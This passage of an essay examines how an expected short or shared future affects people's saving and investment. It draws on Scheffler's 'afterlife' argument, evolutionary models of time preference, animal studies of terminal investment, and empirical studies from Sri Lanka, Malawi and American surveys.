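All this assumes that a goal with no future is worth as much today as ever, an assumption Scheffler's lectures challenge. He asks his audience to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. Since much of their horror would be for the people they love, he adds a second case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has had a baby for more than twenty-five years, so humanity will die out without anyone having to die early.

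Scheffler conjectures that people in either situation would lose confidence in much of what they do. Cancer research would seem less worthwhile, both because success may be a long way off and because its value lies in sparing many people from the disease over a long time. The same goes for much building, political reform and environmental protection. Artists and scholars would be working for an audience about to vanish, and members of a tradition would have nobody to pass it on to. More tentatively, he suggests that even reading a novel or eating an excellent meal might lose something, since people may understand a good life as part of a chain of generations. He thinks relief from severe pain would still matter, and he expects friendship to keep much of its importance. Games might also keep their appeal, since a goal such as winning at Monopoly has no purpose outside the game.

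A shared end would then stop the violin maker's money from helping her school later, and would also reduce what it can do now. She has little reason, for example, to train an apprentice who will have nobody to teach.

If the prospect of a common end halved the value of everything she could buy, at every date, she would have no more reason to save, because spending now and spending later would lose value equally. If the hazard of everyone dying is 20 per cent a year, she should still spend 15 per cent of her savings. If Scheffler's conjecture is right, she would move money from the school and the cure towards dinners and painkillers. She might also have less to spend, since a person who finds little worth buying has less reason to work.

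One motive for saving would grow stronger. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, points out that people in James's novel hoard goods because they know that no younger generation will look after them in old age. Scheffler argues that this worry doesn't explain the whole catastrophe. He finds it incredible that people would face the end of humanity calmly even if robots cared for the last generation in comfort. He may well be right about their feelings, but people with such robots would have much less reason to hoard.

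He also considers whether his observation is just that people give up on goals they can't reach. He agrees that they do, but finds it more surprising that they work so willingly for goals they expect others to reach after their own death. Cancer researchers, for example, aren't deterred by their own mortality. This supports the dynastic calculation above, which only makes sense if people care what happens after they die.

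Harry Frankfurt, who commented on the lectures, objected that people would still value things they value for their own sake. A painter could find great satisfaction in a marvellous painting that nobody would be alive to admire after doomsday. In *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, Altshuler replies that valuing a thing differs from valuing the labour of making it. He imagines Frankfurt alone with writing materials on an island that will sink soon after Frankfurt's death, and doubts that Frankfurt would bother to write his reply to Scheffler. Most creative work is hard, and part of its reward is that other people recognise it as good.

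Altshuler's island example removes the living audience as well as the future one, so it gives his argument less support than it needs. Timmerman's example removes only the future audience. A sculptor is carving ice for a one-night exhibition, with no photographs allowed, when she learns that humanity has become infertile. The same guests will see the sculpture and enjoy it just as much, so Timmerman thinks she would be wrong to value her work less. The same reasoning applies to a violin made for tonight's recital, but a violin built to last three hundred years would lose most of its use.

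Much of the disagreement is about whether to predict people's reactions or to judge them. Susan Wolf, another commentator, grants that news of extinction would be disorienting at first. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she sees no good reason why people shouldn't eventually "snap out of it" and go on making beautiful things and helping one another. Timmerman goes further and argues that most people could make up for what they lost, since most jobs already serve the living. Nobody would have reason to conserve fuel for later generations or set up family trusts, so money now meant for the distant future could relieve extreme poverty instead. On this view, people facing a common end have strong reason to spend on the present, and much of that spending would go to others. Scheffler doubts that people would find substitutes as meaningful as what they had lost. Timmerman's argument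 doesn't settle that, because it concerns what people ought to do.

The kind of collective end people expect also matters. Altshuler notes that saving the African rhino would be pointless if an asteroid were about to destroy the planet, but might become more urgent if only humans were dying out, since the rhinos would survive.

Mark Johnston argues in Boston Review that some goods, such as food, music and company, must be worth having whatever comes next. Humanity will end some day, and if a life had value only when valuable lives came after it, the last generation's lives would have none. Their parents' lives would then have no value either, and so on back to the beginning, which Johnston compares to a Ponzi scheme.

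His argument rules out total dependence on the future but allows partial dependence. If each generation's life is worth 1 for its own joys plus half the worth of the next generation's life, then the last generation's life is worth 1, the one before it 1.5, the one before that 1.75, and those far from the end almost 2. This fits Scheffler's own view that people don't need humanity to last forever, only for a healthy and indefinitely long time after them. It would also explain why a common end could strip a goal of its value if it came in a month but not if it came in a billion years.

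Scheffler also concluded that in some respects the survival of humanity matters more to people than their own. Hiller compares this to a traveller who crosses a desert with a dozen apples and a dozen oranges. Losing the apples does no great harm, and losing the oranges as well is fatal, but that doesn't make oranges more valuable than apples. Wolf and Frankfurt objected that if people need a human future in order to enjoy their own lives, their concern for it is partly self-regarding. Johnston reports Scheffler's reply that it matters little whether this concern is called "egoism". The ranking also matters little for spending, since a goal can depend on later people whether or not they matter more than the agent does.

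Altshuler accepts that many projects depend on a human future, but argues that people stay calm about their own deaths because they have chosen projects to suit mortal lives. If so, a generation that grew up knowing it was the last might likewise choose projects that don't depend on later generations. Scheffler thought such a generation would lack confidence in its activities from the start. Neither has evidence from people in that position, but Altshuler's argument gives some reason to expect the greatest loss of purpose among people who learn of the end late, when their plans already depend on a long future.

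Scheffler also expects people to be less keen to have children who would die within a month of their parents. This matters for fitness maximisers because they have no long run to grow in if everyone's future ends together, and they have no other goal to switch to, whereas the violin maker can still enjoy her dinners.

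## Does a short life make fitness maximisers impatient too?

A fitness maximiser has no pleasures to enjoy sooner, but it can still die before it benefits from an investment. In the standard models, natural selection favours impatience, at least when the danger affects adults more than their young. Under that condition, an agent that hurries because its life is short is not at a disadvantage simply for hurrying.

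### Offspring this year or next

*The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference* (Robson, Szentes and Iantchev, 2012) starts with an animal that breeds at most twice. It always reaches its first breeding season, survives to a second with probability p, and then dies. It has a fixed stock of food, i, to divide between the two seasons. If it uses an amount x in a season, it has u(x) offspring that season, and each extra portion of food adds fewer offspring than the one before. Offspring divide their own food as their parent did, so each way of dividing it defines a type.

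The animals that breed for the first time this year have parents of two ages. Some were born to last year's first-time breeders, and the rest to animals that first bred the year before that and lived to breed again. Once a type's numbers settle into steady growth by a factor λ each year, these two sources of offspring give

λ² = λu(x) + pu(i − x).

The type with the largest λ eventually outnumbers the others. At its division of food, moving a little from one season to the other can't raise λ any further, so the gain in one term on the right must exactly match the loss in the other. This requires

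u′(now) = (p/λ) u′(later),

where u′ is the number of extra offspring from a little more food. The animal should therefore count an offspring next year as worth only p/λ of an offspring this year. The p is there because the parent may not live to have it. The λ is there because an offspring born this year can itself leave λ descendants by next year. As yearly rates, the discount is mortality plus population growth, much like the consumer's ρ + h, with growth in the place of pure time preference.

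Suppose the number of offspring rises with the square root of the food, so that four times the food yields twice the offspring, and the population is steady (λ = 1). The best share of food to use in the first season is then 1/(1 + p²), where p is the chance of surviving to the second. An animal with a 90 per cent chance of surviving should use about 55 per cent of its food in the first season, and one with a 50 per cent chance should use 80 per cent. Population growth also raises this share. If the population grew by 10 per cent a year, the animal with the 90 per cent chance should use 60 per cent in the first season.

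A patient animal, one that ignored the risk of death, would divide its food equally and be less fit than one that took the risk into account. If the chance of survival is 50 per cent and the fittest type's numbers stay constant, the patient type's numbers fall by about 4 per cent a year. After fifty years, they are roughly a seventh of what they would have been with the better division.

### Which dangers make haste worthwhile

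In this example only adults are at risk, since every newborn reaches its first season. Suppose instead that a new predator halves everyone's chance of surviving the year, newborns included. The growth factor λ halves along with p, so p/λ stays the same, and so does the best division of food. Hurrying would gain nothing because the offspring would be in as much danger as the parent. *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (Robson and Samuelson, 2008) finds the same in a model with many ages, where a uniform rise in the death rate lowers the growth rate by an equal amount and leaves their sum unchanged.

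A population that halves every year soon disappears unless it recovers, and whether impatience is favoured depends on how it recovers. If the survivors have more food each and produce more young, λ can return to 1 while p stays low, and selection then favours impatience. If the population recovers because fewer animals starve, p itself recovers and there is no extra reason to hurry. A high death rate is therefore not enough to predict impatience, which depends on whether an adult's own prospects have worsened compared with those of the offspring it could have now.

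The basic theory also predicts less impatience than researchers have found in people. Robson and Samuelson cite estimates that yearly mortality among hunter-gatherers runs from 1 per cent at age ten to 4 per cent at sixty. Human numbers barely grew over most of the past two million years, so selection should have produced discount rates of a few per cent. Some studies of modern people have found rates of 12 to 20 per cent. According to *Fisher on the evolution of time preference*, the biologist R. A. Fisher had already noticed a related gap between interest rates on money and the much lower actual rates of population growth.

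Robson and Samuelson's explanation is that famines, epidemics and bad winters strike whole populations at once. Suppose that in ordinary years a population grows by 2 per cent and 2 per cent of adults die. About once a century, an epidemic kills 86 per cent of people at every age, which brings long-run growth to zero and average mortality over all years to about 2.9 per cent. Selection then favours a discount rate of 4 per cent, not the 2.9 per cent that someone would expect from those two averages alone. The epidemic removes the same proportion of every family line, whether its members had their children early or late, so it doesn't affect which timing does best. In all the other years, a parent who delays a birth by a year has a 2 per cent chance of dying first, and the child would be born into a population that is 2 per cent larger, so it would make up a smaller share of it.

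Present-day hunter-gatherer groups often grow by more than 2 per cent a year. This would fit a history of steady growth and sudden crashes, although these groups may differ from our ancestors. At that growth rate, the mechanism adds about one percentage point in this example. It could explain part of the gap, but hardly a discount rate of 12 per cent.

*Impatience and aggregate risk* considers the extreme case of a population that either doubles each year or dies out. Selection can act only if the population keeps doubling, because if everyone dies, it makes no difference how patient they were. The risk of everyone dying at once therefore gives a fitness maximiser no reason to change its plans. It does give the violin maker a reason, because it threatens her future dinners as much as the risk of her own death would.

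Disasters may also affect some ages more than others. Robson and Samuelson show that if the shocks to different ages are similar in size but don't coincide perfectly, selection favours slightly lower discount rates that decline with age. In a variant where infant survival fluctuates with the parents' age, the rates rise with age instead.

### When kin can carry on

An animal that dies before its second breeding season loses that season, but an heir can take over its burrow or store of food. *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (Hansson and Stuart, 1990) models people who live for a single period and invest in children who are genetically identical to them. Every saver is certain to die before the investment pays off, but this doesn't matter because a genetic copy collects the return. Selection then favours people who act as if they gave each generation's welfare per head the same weight.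 They discount only at the rate of population growth, and mortality adds nothing to their discount rate. They are much like the violin maker when she cares only about her school and trusts her heirs completely. This paper was one of two that Hanson recommended when he raised the question of evolved values in 1997.

The result depends on heirs receiving the savings. Collins (2011), in *Consumption and fitness*, points out that Hansson and Stuart assume that property is secure, and that the risk of theft may have been a serious obstacle to the evolution of saving. He adds in *Natural selection and saving* (2013) that people in rich Western countries save far less than the model implies.

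A fitness maximiser may also discount the future because its children carry only half of its genes. Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, reasons that selection should therefore make a mother value a benefit to her daughter half as much as the same benefit to herself at the same age. If a generation lasts 28.9 years, as it did in Taiwan in 1906, halving the value once a generation amounts to a discount rate of 2.4 per cent a year.

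Rogers then used birth and death records to work out discount rates for people of different ages, allowing for the chance that the benefit would go to a child or grandchild instead. Using fertility data from nineteenth-century Utah, he calculated that a woman of twenty should discount a benefit to survival by 5.9 per cent a year if it is five years away, but by only 3.2 per cent if it is twenty years away. For delays of more than fifty years, the rate is about 2 per cent at every age.

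Rogers compared a population in which women live for 20 years on average with one in which they live for 80, and found nearly the same discount rates in both. He assumed that neither population was growing, so the one with high mortality must also have high fertility. Its members are less likely to be alive when a delayed benefit arrives, but those who survive will have more children because of it, and the two effects almost cancel.

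Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment on Rogers's paper, accept his general approach but not his figure of 2 per cent, because the rate depends on the mother's age. A mother aged 25 who invests for her newborn daughter's twenty-fifth year should discount at 2.8 per cent. For a mother of 30 investing for her daughter's thirtieth year, the same argument gives 2.3 per cent. A single interest rate can't match both, so some mothers would make no such transfer at all. In the later model by Robson and colleagues, sexual reproduction can make people more patient, because parents put more into their own survival and less into their offspring's, and adults who live longer have more reason to wait.

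*The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers* (Chu, Chien and Lee, 2008) models how an animal divides the energy it gathers among growth, survival, births and transfers to its young. Suppose a juvenile can't breed until age five and could receive extra food at age two or age three. Food at either age raises its fertility only if it survives to five, so the chance of dying between two and three has no direct effect on which it should prefer. It should still be impatient, because eating earlier makes it bigger sooner, and a bigger animal gathers more food. Mortality directly affects its preference only once it can breed. From then on, producing young takes more energy as the animal ages, which makes it more impatient.

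Chu and colleagues therefore expect impatience to be high at birth, fall until about maturity and rise again in later life. Food from adults flattens this curve because juveniles no longer have to rely on what they gather themselves. Rogers instead finds that impatience is highest in young adults and lower in older ones. Both Rogers and Chu and colleagues conclude that selection produces impatience in adults, but the age at which it peaks in their models depends on assumptions about bodies and families that they cannot check against our ancestors.

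### Hurried births and hurried dinners

A fitness maximiser may shift resources towards the present as its own prospects worsen, just as an agent with other goals does. But its spending produces offspring that go on to breed, whereas a dinner leaves nothing behind. The animal with an even chance of surviving, for example, puts 80 per cent of its food into offspring this year. Similarly, the annual plant's seed counts as spending only within a single season, because over many years its lineage grows through seed.

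Suppose a fitness maximiser takes over the violin maker's 100 units of savings, with the same 20 per cent hazard and 10 per cent growth. If its heirs can invest the money as well as it can, its coming death gives it no reason to spend the savings. They will be worth 165 units after five years, whether it or its heirs hold them. The violin maker who cares only about dinners will have 78 left by then if she is still alive. The fitness maximiser should hurry to use only what it can't pass on, such as its strength or its skills. It might work itself to death to raise one more child or set up one more copy of itself.

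An observer could not tell the two agents apart by their impatience alone. People are especially hard to classify because they seem to want both present goals and fitness. Collins describes a model by the economists Robert Barro and Gary Becker in which people value both their own consumption and the number of children they have, and must give up some of one to get more of the other. The biologist Alan Grafen asked what evolutionary purpose the consumption serves. Hansson and Stuart avoid the question by treating consumption as if it were fitness, which made more sense when an extra meal could decide whether a child lived.

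Robson and Samuelson suggest that selection gave people tastes for food, shelter and status rather than a habit of calculating how many descendants each choice would produce. If so, urgency that once led people to have children earlier might now lead them to satisfy those tastes sooner instead. The same evolved response could then increase fitness in one environment and reduce it in another.

### What threatened animals do

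Differences between species fit the theory reasonably well. Robson and colleagues note that predators usually kill a smaller share of birds than of ground-dwelling mammals of similar size. Birds also put more into maintaining their bodies, and may live even longer than lower predation alone would explain. Mammals that live in trees, where predators have more trouble reaching them, also outlive comparable mammals on the ground. But birds and mammals differ in many other ways. These comparisons also concern habits that evolved over a very long time, so they don't show that an individual animal changes its plans when its own life is in danger.

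The biologist George Williams argued in 1966 that an animal with little chance of breeding again should put more effort into its present brood, even if the effort shortens its life. This is called the terminal investment hypothesis. Robson and colleagues describe the choice as one of dividing food between breeding and staying alive. The animal should compare the extra young it can have now with the increase in its chance of survival, multiplied by the value of its future if it survives. An incurable illness lowers the value of that future, so breeding becomes the better use of food. A curable illness may instead favour staying alive, because food used to fight it improves the chance of survival more than usual.

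Biologists have combined these possibilities in a threshold model, which Foo, Lagisz and colleagues (2023) set out to test in *The influence of immune challenges on the mean and variance*. Under this model, an animal facing a mild threat should hold back on breeding and protect itself, but beyond some level of danger it should switch to breeding as hard as it can. Old animals should switch at a lower level of danger because they have less future to protect.

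*Senescent birds redouble reproductive effort when ill* (Velando, Drummond and Torres, 2006) reports the best-known experiment supporting terminal investment. Before the eggs were laid, the researchers injected mature and old male blue-footed boobies, which are long-lived seabirds, with lipopolysaccharide. This material from the outer membrane of bacteria provokes an immune response without causing an infection. Breeding success fell among mature males but rose by 98 per cent among old males, as the threshold model predicts.

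A sick bird that raises fewer chicks may be trying as hard as it can and failing, and some parasites manipulate their hosts' behaviour. Injecting a harmless substance instead lets researchers be more confident that they are seeing the animal's response to the threat rather than damage from disease. The immune response still takes energy that the animal could have used for breeding.

Other experiments also seemed to support terminal investment. House sparrows that received a vaccine were more likely to lay a replacement clutch and raised heavier nestlings. In *Enhanced male coloration after immune challenge increases reproductive potential*, male blue-footed boobies that received a diphtheria and tetanus vaccine put more effort into courtship signals than untreated males, and lost more weight. An earlier review had counted the studies with statistically significant results and found that most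 supported terminal investment.

Counting significant results ignores the size of the effects and how far opposite results cancel out. Foo and colleagues combined the measured effects from 96 papers on 54 species, covering more than 11,000 animals that had received either a non-living immune challenge or a control treatment. On average, the challenged animals invested about 5 per cent less in reproduction. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 9 per cent less to 1 per cent more, so there may have been no average effect, but a large general increase is very unlikely. Direct measures of output, such as the number and size of eggs, fell by a statistically significant 9 per cent.

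Old animals were the exception, with an average increase of 18 per cent. They differed significantly from young animals, as the threshold model predicts, but their own increase was too uncertain to rule out zero. The estimate for old animals rested on only 33 of 506 measurements, mostly from insects, and the difference between old and young was no longer significant when Foo and colleagues measured the effects another way. The near-doubling among old boobies is therefore far from typical. In bird studies generally, experimenters who didn't know which birds had received the challenge reported less favourable effects than those who knew or didn't say whether they knew, which is another reason for caution about striking results.

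Responses also became about 12 per cent more variable after a challenge. This could mean some animals were switching to breeding while others in the same group protected themselves, though a second analysis didn't confirm the increase. Short-lived species were no more likely to show terminal investment than long-lived ones.

Experiments since 2023 have added to the doubts about injections. In *Age, but not an immune challenge, triggers terminal investment in the Pacific field cricket*, crickets increased their reproductive investment as they aged but not in response to the immune challenge. In *An immune challenge induces a decline in parental effort*, Martínez-Flores, Montoya and Torres (2024) studied brown boobies, close relatives of the blue-footed kind, and injected one parent in each pair with lipopolysaccharide during incubation. The injected parent did less for the brood, and its mate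 made up for it. A bird with a reliable partner can therefore protect itself with less harm to its chicks, so it does not face a simple choice between breeding and survival.

Animals may also hold back near the end of life because restraint increases their fitness. *Deterioration, death and the evolution of reproductive restraint in late life* (McNamara, Houston and colleagues, 2009) develops a theory of this kind. An animal that will die at a fixed time, as an annual plant does at the end of its season, gains nothing by saving its strength. But if accumulated damage will kill it, and breeding adds to the damage, an animal in poor condition can live longer by breeding less. Foo and colleagues describe a mathematical model of this kind in which most threatened animals do better by reducing their effort.

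Observers of ageing animals can't easily tell restraint from weakness. Hammers, Richardson and colleagues (2012), in *Age-Dependent Terminal Declines in Reproductive Output in a Wild Bird*, report that output falls towards the end of life, whereas a simple reading of terminal investment predicts a rise. But an ageing bird might put more effort into breeding than ever and still raise fewer chicks.

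*Experimentally increased brood size accelerates actuarial senescence and increases subsequent reproductive effort* (2020) comes closer to the original question because the experiment it describes actually shortened lives. Researchers added chicks to the nests of some wild jackdaws throughout the birds' lives. Raising one enlarged brood had no detectable effect on the parents' survival, but raising them throughout life made the risk of death rise faster with age. These birds then put more effort into later broods, as terminal investment predicts for animals with less time left.

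## Do people who expect a short future save and invest less?

Researchers can't shorten people's lives to see how they respond, as biologists can with wild jackdaws, so economists have studied what people do when something else changes their life expectancy, such as an inherited disease, safer childbirth or a new life-saving drug. In the best of these studies, people who could expect to live longer got more schooling, and in one they also saved more. Evidence about threats that would kill everyone together, such as nuclear war, is much weaker.

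Whatever shortens people's lives usually affects their choices in other ways. Illness makes it harder to study and earn. Poverty is bad for health and leaves people with little to save. Someone with a fatal illness may save more than before, to pay medical bills. A good test therefore changes how long people expect to live and as little else as possible.

In theory, a longer expected life has a clearer effect on schooling than on saving. Under Barro and Friedman's rule, each extra year in which to use a skill makes it more worth learning. Saving could rise or fall. An agent that lives off its holdings, like the violin maker, should save more when its hazard falls, but most people also live off wages. They need more savings if they expect a longer retirement, and may need less if they expect more years of healthy work.

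### Schooling and the years left to use it

Huntington's disease is a fatal inherited brain disorder that usually appears in middle age. Each child of an affected parent has a 50 per cent chance of carrying the mutation. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, compared people who had the same initial risk but differed in whether they carried the mutation. Those with the mutation completed less education and less job training. The elasticity of college attendance with respect to life expectancy was about 1.0, so a 10 per cent shorter life expectancy went with about 10 per cent lower college attendance.

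Each child of a carrier has an even chance of inheriting the mutation, so carriers and non-carriers should not differ on average in their parents' wealth or in the strain of growing up with a sick parent. But the disease also damages movement, mood and thinking, often for years before it kills. Students with early symptoms may leave college because the work has become too hard. Students without symptoms may expect to stop working long before they die, which reduces the return on a degree just as an early death would. Oster and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that people invest less when they expect fewer healthy years, but the effect of lifespan alone could be smaller.

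Sri Lanka offers a case without that problem. Between 1946 and 1953, deaths in childbirth there fell from 1.8 to 0.5 per 100 live births as the government expanded free maternity care, added midwives and introduced free ambulances. Women had five children on average, so at the old rate about one in eleven would die giving birth. In *Life Expectancy and Human Capital Investments*, Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney compared 19 districts to see whether girls' education then rose faster than boys', and whether the difference was largest in the districts where deaths in childbirth had fallen most.

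If a district opened better schools or eliminated a childhood disease, boys would benefit too, so comparing girls with boys removes most of these influences. Childbirth kills women after they have finished school, so the girls who could now expect to live longer were no healthier at school than they would otherwise have been.

Safer childbirth added 1.5 years, or 4.1 per cent, to the time a 15-year-old girl could expect to live before age 65. Girls' schooling rose by 0.17 years, or 4.0 per cent, which is about 0.11 years of school for each extra year of life expectancy. Female literacy rose by one percentage point, or 2.5 per cent. Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney calculate that schooling and literacy rise by between 0.6 and 1.0 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in life expectancy, an elasticity close to the figure for Huntington's disease.

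It is hard to say whether this effect is as large as theory predicts. By Barro and Friedman's rule, the change would only slightly lower the yearly return that schooling must offer, from about 2.7 to 2.6 per cent of its cost. How much more schooling that justifies depends on how quickly the benefits of extra years diminish. In the simplified model that Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney use, they don't diminish, because each extra year raises earnings by the same percentage. If girls discount the future at 5 per cent a year, face the whole risk of childbirth at 25 and otherwise live to 65, the model would imply about six more years of school, not 0.17. The Sri Lankan results therefore support the predicted direction of the effect, but they are a weak test of its size.

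The main weakness is that nobody recorded what families believed. Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney assume that people noticed when a large and very visible danger almost disappeared, which seems likely. Girls might also have stayed at school longer because their mothers survived, but the number of orphans fell much too little to account for the result. Safer childbirth may also have changed how many children girls expected to have, which is harder to rule out. This change could have made schooling more or less valuable to them, depending on whether they would use it mainly in raising children or in paid work.

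Parents also make many of the decisions about a child's schooling. The Sri Lankan parents invested in daughters who could now expect longer lives, much as the violin maker might save for her grandchildren. Their choices suggest that people invest more when the benefits will last longer, but provide little evidence about whether people become more patient when they themselves expect to live longer.

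### Saving after HIV treatment reached rural Malawi

Baranov and Kohler (2017), in *The Impact of AIDS Treatment on Savings and Human Capital Investment*, used a difference in access to AIDS treatment in rural Malawi to study what people do when death becomes less likely. Malawi's government began to offer free antiretroviral drugs, which slow the progress of AIDS, in 2004. At first, the typical household in a long-running survey of rural families was about 27 kilometres from the nearest clinic with the drugs. Shortly before the 2008 round of the survey, clinics in the survey areas began to offer them, and the typical distance fell to about 9 kilometres. Few villagers had a car or motorcycle, and many patients gave up treatment because they couldn't afford the journey.

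The survey covered up to 4,000 people in 120 villages. Baranov and Kohler followed those who took part in all three rounds from 2006 to 2010, and asked whether people near a clinic changed their behaviour more than people further away. Only 20 per cent of respondents had savings before the drugs arrived. For a household at the average distance, living 5.8 kilometres closer to a clinic raised the chance of having any savings by 7 percentage points in 2008 and 10 points in 2010. Total savings rose by about half, although this estimate is less precise because many households reported none.

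People nearer the clinics also spent more on their children's education, and the children completed about 0.3 more years of school. They didn't spend more on clothes, or on seed and fertiliser, which pay off within a season. Their reported earnings also stayed the same. A longer expected future would produce this pattern. If the families had become richer, they would probably have bought more of everything.

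The results were similar among respondents who tested negative for HIV, who made up 96 per cent of the sample, so the drugs probably didn't raise saving just by returning sick people to work. These respondents benefited because a future infection had become less likely to kill them. The burden of caring for sick relatives and orphans didn't explain the results either. The disease progresses slowly, so few people had yet had time to benefit directly from treatment.

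Unlike the Sri Lankan study, this study also recorded how likely people thought they were to die within five years. Respondents answered by moving up to ten beans onto a plate. The average answer was 39 per cent, but the actual risk for people in their late thirties was about 10 per cent. As constant hazards, these are nearly 10 per cent and 2 per cent a year, and the difference would add about four percentage points to the yearly spending rate of an agent with γ = 2. The typical respondent went to three funerals a month, and Baranov and Kohler suggest that seeing so much death led people to overestimate their own risk.

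Access to treatment reduced these fears. Living six kilometres closer to a clinic added 6.0 years to the life expectancy implied by people's answers. Baranov and Kohler calculate that each extra year of expected life raised the saving rate by 0.2 percentage points. They also compared boys with girls, whose expected gains differed, and estimate that each year added to a child's own life expectancy led to about 0.1 more years of schooling. The estimate for Sri Lanka half a century earlier is almost the same.

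The evidence for the schooling result is stronger than for the saving result, because the survey has no savings data from before 2006. Households near clinics might already have been starting to save more for some other reason. Baranov and Kohler estimated earlier savings from earnings and other characteristics and found no such trend, but these estimates are weaker evidence than recorded savings would be. The survey also counted only cash, bank accounts and savings groups, so a farmer who sold a cow and kept the money would appear to have saved more without becoming any wealthier.

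Households near clinics differed a little from the others before treatment arrived. They were more likely to have metal roofs and mobile phones. Their fear of death was also higher, so part of its later fall could have been a return to normal. The results hold after adjusting for all of these differences. Relief from anxiety is harder to rule out as an explanation, since a less worried person might plan better without consciously expecting to live longer.

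Saving for medical costs could bias the result in either direction. A family that had been putting money aside for illness and funerals might save less once treatment was available. Another might start saving to pay for trips to the clinic, but those trips cost less for people who live nearby, so this doesn't easily explain why they saved the most.

An earlier study in Malawi, in which people learned the result of an HIV test, found no effect on saving. But according to Baranov and Kohler, the news changed people's beliefs only briefly, so the study couldn't show how a lasting change in expectations would affect saving. The drug programme gives the best available evidence on saving, despite its gaps, because it changed the risk of death from outside, the change reached people who weren't ill, and researchers could see that beliefs changed too.

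Savings and years of schooling show whether people invest in their own and their children's futures, but not whose descendants or wealth will make up a larger share in a century. The Malawian survey followed people for only about two years after the drugs arrived, and Baranov and Kohler chose not to study births. In Sri Lanka, safer childbirth gave couples a reason to have more children as well as to educate their daughters longer, and some families may have preferred a few well-educated children to many.

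### What people believe about their own survival

Even without a change as sudden as the arrival of HIV drugs, people differ in how long they expect to live. *YOLO* (Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle, 2019) examined whether these differences help explain who saves. It surveyed nearly 5,000 Americans aged 28 to 78 about how likely they thought they were to survive the next one, two, five or ten years.

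Compared with official life tables, young respondents underestimated their chance of surviving by as much as 7 percentage points, while those past retirement overestimated their chance of living another ten years by as much as 10. Heimer and colleagues attribute these errors to the causes of death people think about. Young people gave more weight to rare, vivid events such as plane crashes, while older people thought more about ordinary ageing, which they had so far come through better than most.

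People who were more optimistic about surviving also saved more. The next table gives the estimated share of respondents with each saving habit, among those two standard deviations below and above average in optimism.

| Monthly habit | Very pessimistic | Very optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Spends more than they earn | 13% | 5% |
| Spends everything they earn | 40% | 24% |
| Saves about 10% | 33% | 50% |
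| Saves about 25% | 11% | 17% |

These large differences are between opposite extremes. A more typical difference in optimism was linked to a difference in saving about as large as that between people who did and didn't understand basic finance. The link remained after Heimer and colleagues controlled for age, income, education and willingness to take risks. Among people near or past retirement, beliefs about survival mattered roughly as much as the wish to leave an inheritance.

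Optimism about survival could be part of a cheerful or careful temperament that also makes people save. One of the survey's side questions gives some reason to doubt this. People who were pessimistic about their own survival gave higher estimates of how many Americans die in plane crashes, but not of how many are struck by lightning. A person who saw danger everywhere should have given higher estimates of both. Still, someone who smokes, works in a dangerous job or has a bad heart may have good reason to expect a short life and may have no savings for other reasons.

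In the survey, Heimer and colleagues gave a random half of the respondents the official survival figures for someone of about their age. People who saw the figures ended up with much the same beliefs about their own survival as those who didn't, so the experiment couldn't provide good evidence of whether correcting those beliefs changes saving plans.

To estimate how much these errors matter over a lifetime, Heimer and colleagues put them into a standard model of saving in place of the official figures. Young people in the model then saved 26 per cent too little, and retirees ran down their savings 27 per cent more slowly. In an earlier draft, the shortfall among the young was only 10 per cent, so the exact figure depends on the modelling. The model also assumes that people act on their survival beliefs in the way economists expect, so its results aren't evidence that they do.

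### When poverty resembles a short future

Poor people tend to die younger and to discount the future more heavily. In *The desperation threshold*, Du Buisson de Courson (2026) argues against explaining the second fact by the first, because poor people discount more heavily even over a few weeks, when the risk of dying hardly matters. Each year about ten million Americans on low incomes take out short-term loans at interest rates of around 400 per cent a year, or about 15 per cent for a fortnight. Even the violin maker, who expects to live only five more years, has less than a 1 per cent chance of dying in the next two weeks.

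Needing money now is a common but incomplete explanation for why poor people prefer to get it sooner. If they will be just as poor next month, they will need it then too. Du Buisson de Courson proposes a model in which what matters most is staying above some critical level of resources, such as enough to pay the rent. Suppose a tenant is on the edge of being able to pay. Another $20 today could easily decide whether she keeps her home. By next month, her situation may be much better or much worse, and an extra $20 would probably change nothing. So she should take the money now, even if she expects to live for another fifty years.

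The same tenant should be unusually patient if she is slightly better off. This month's rent is then safe, but a run of bad luck could still put later payments at risk, so she does best to save some money. In the simplest version of the model, she switches from impatience to patience when her cushion is about 1.2 times the size of a typical shock to her finances. Closeness to disaster, rather than poverty as such, makes people impatient in this model.

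Expecting to become poorer can have the same effect, although in the standard theory of saving, someone who expects a lower income later has more reason to save. In most versions of Du Buisson de Courson's model, a person who can still pay the rent today but expects to lose the home soon anyway should care more about today. A bad diagnosis or a collapsing neighbourhood may lower people's expected income along with their expected lifespan. In studies of short futures, the expected loss of income could therefore either hide a response to the shorter life or be mistaken for one, depending on how close people are to being unable to pay for basic needs.

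The problem is most serious for surveys of beliefs. Heimer and colleagues control for income, but people with the same income may still differ in whether they can pay next week's bills. The problem affects the Sri Lankan comparison far less, because the girls and boys grew up in equally poor families. In Malawi, researchers compared the same people over time and found that households became more likely to save while their earnings stayed the same. Constant poverty can't explain that change, though a new sense of security might.

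### Fear of nuclear war

If everyone dies at once, no heirs are left to save for. So if people respond as the violin maker should, a risk to everyone should reduce saving at least as much as an equal risk to one person, with the largest reduction among people who save for their heirs.

The Cold War provided something close to a test. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, by Russett and Slemrod, cites Gallup polls in which 52 per cent of Americans at the end of 1983 put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50 per cent or higher. By 1989 only 29 per cent did. An even chance over ten years is a hazard of about 7 per cent a year. At that hazard, an agent with γ = 2 should spend an extra 3.5 per cent of its holdings each year if the war would certainly kill it and everyone it cared about.

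In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, Slemrod (1986) argued that this fear affected saving in the United States after the Second World War. He took a standard statistical model of the national saving rate and added measures of how threatened the public felt. Later research also compared countries. These studies suggested that people save less when they fear war more, but national saving also depends on taxes, pensions, house prices and the age of the population. With only a few decades of data, any of these could change along with fear of war by coincidence.

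Comparing individuals avoids part of that difficulty. Russett and Slemrod used telephone surveys from April and October 1990 that asked people how likely they thought nuclear war was and how they were managing their money. Those who were more afraid were less likely to be saving and more likely to be drawing down their savings. They also tended to have less favourable changes in saving and to plan to save less in future. The relationship held after adjusting for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics.

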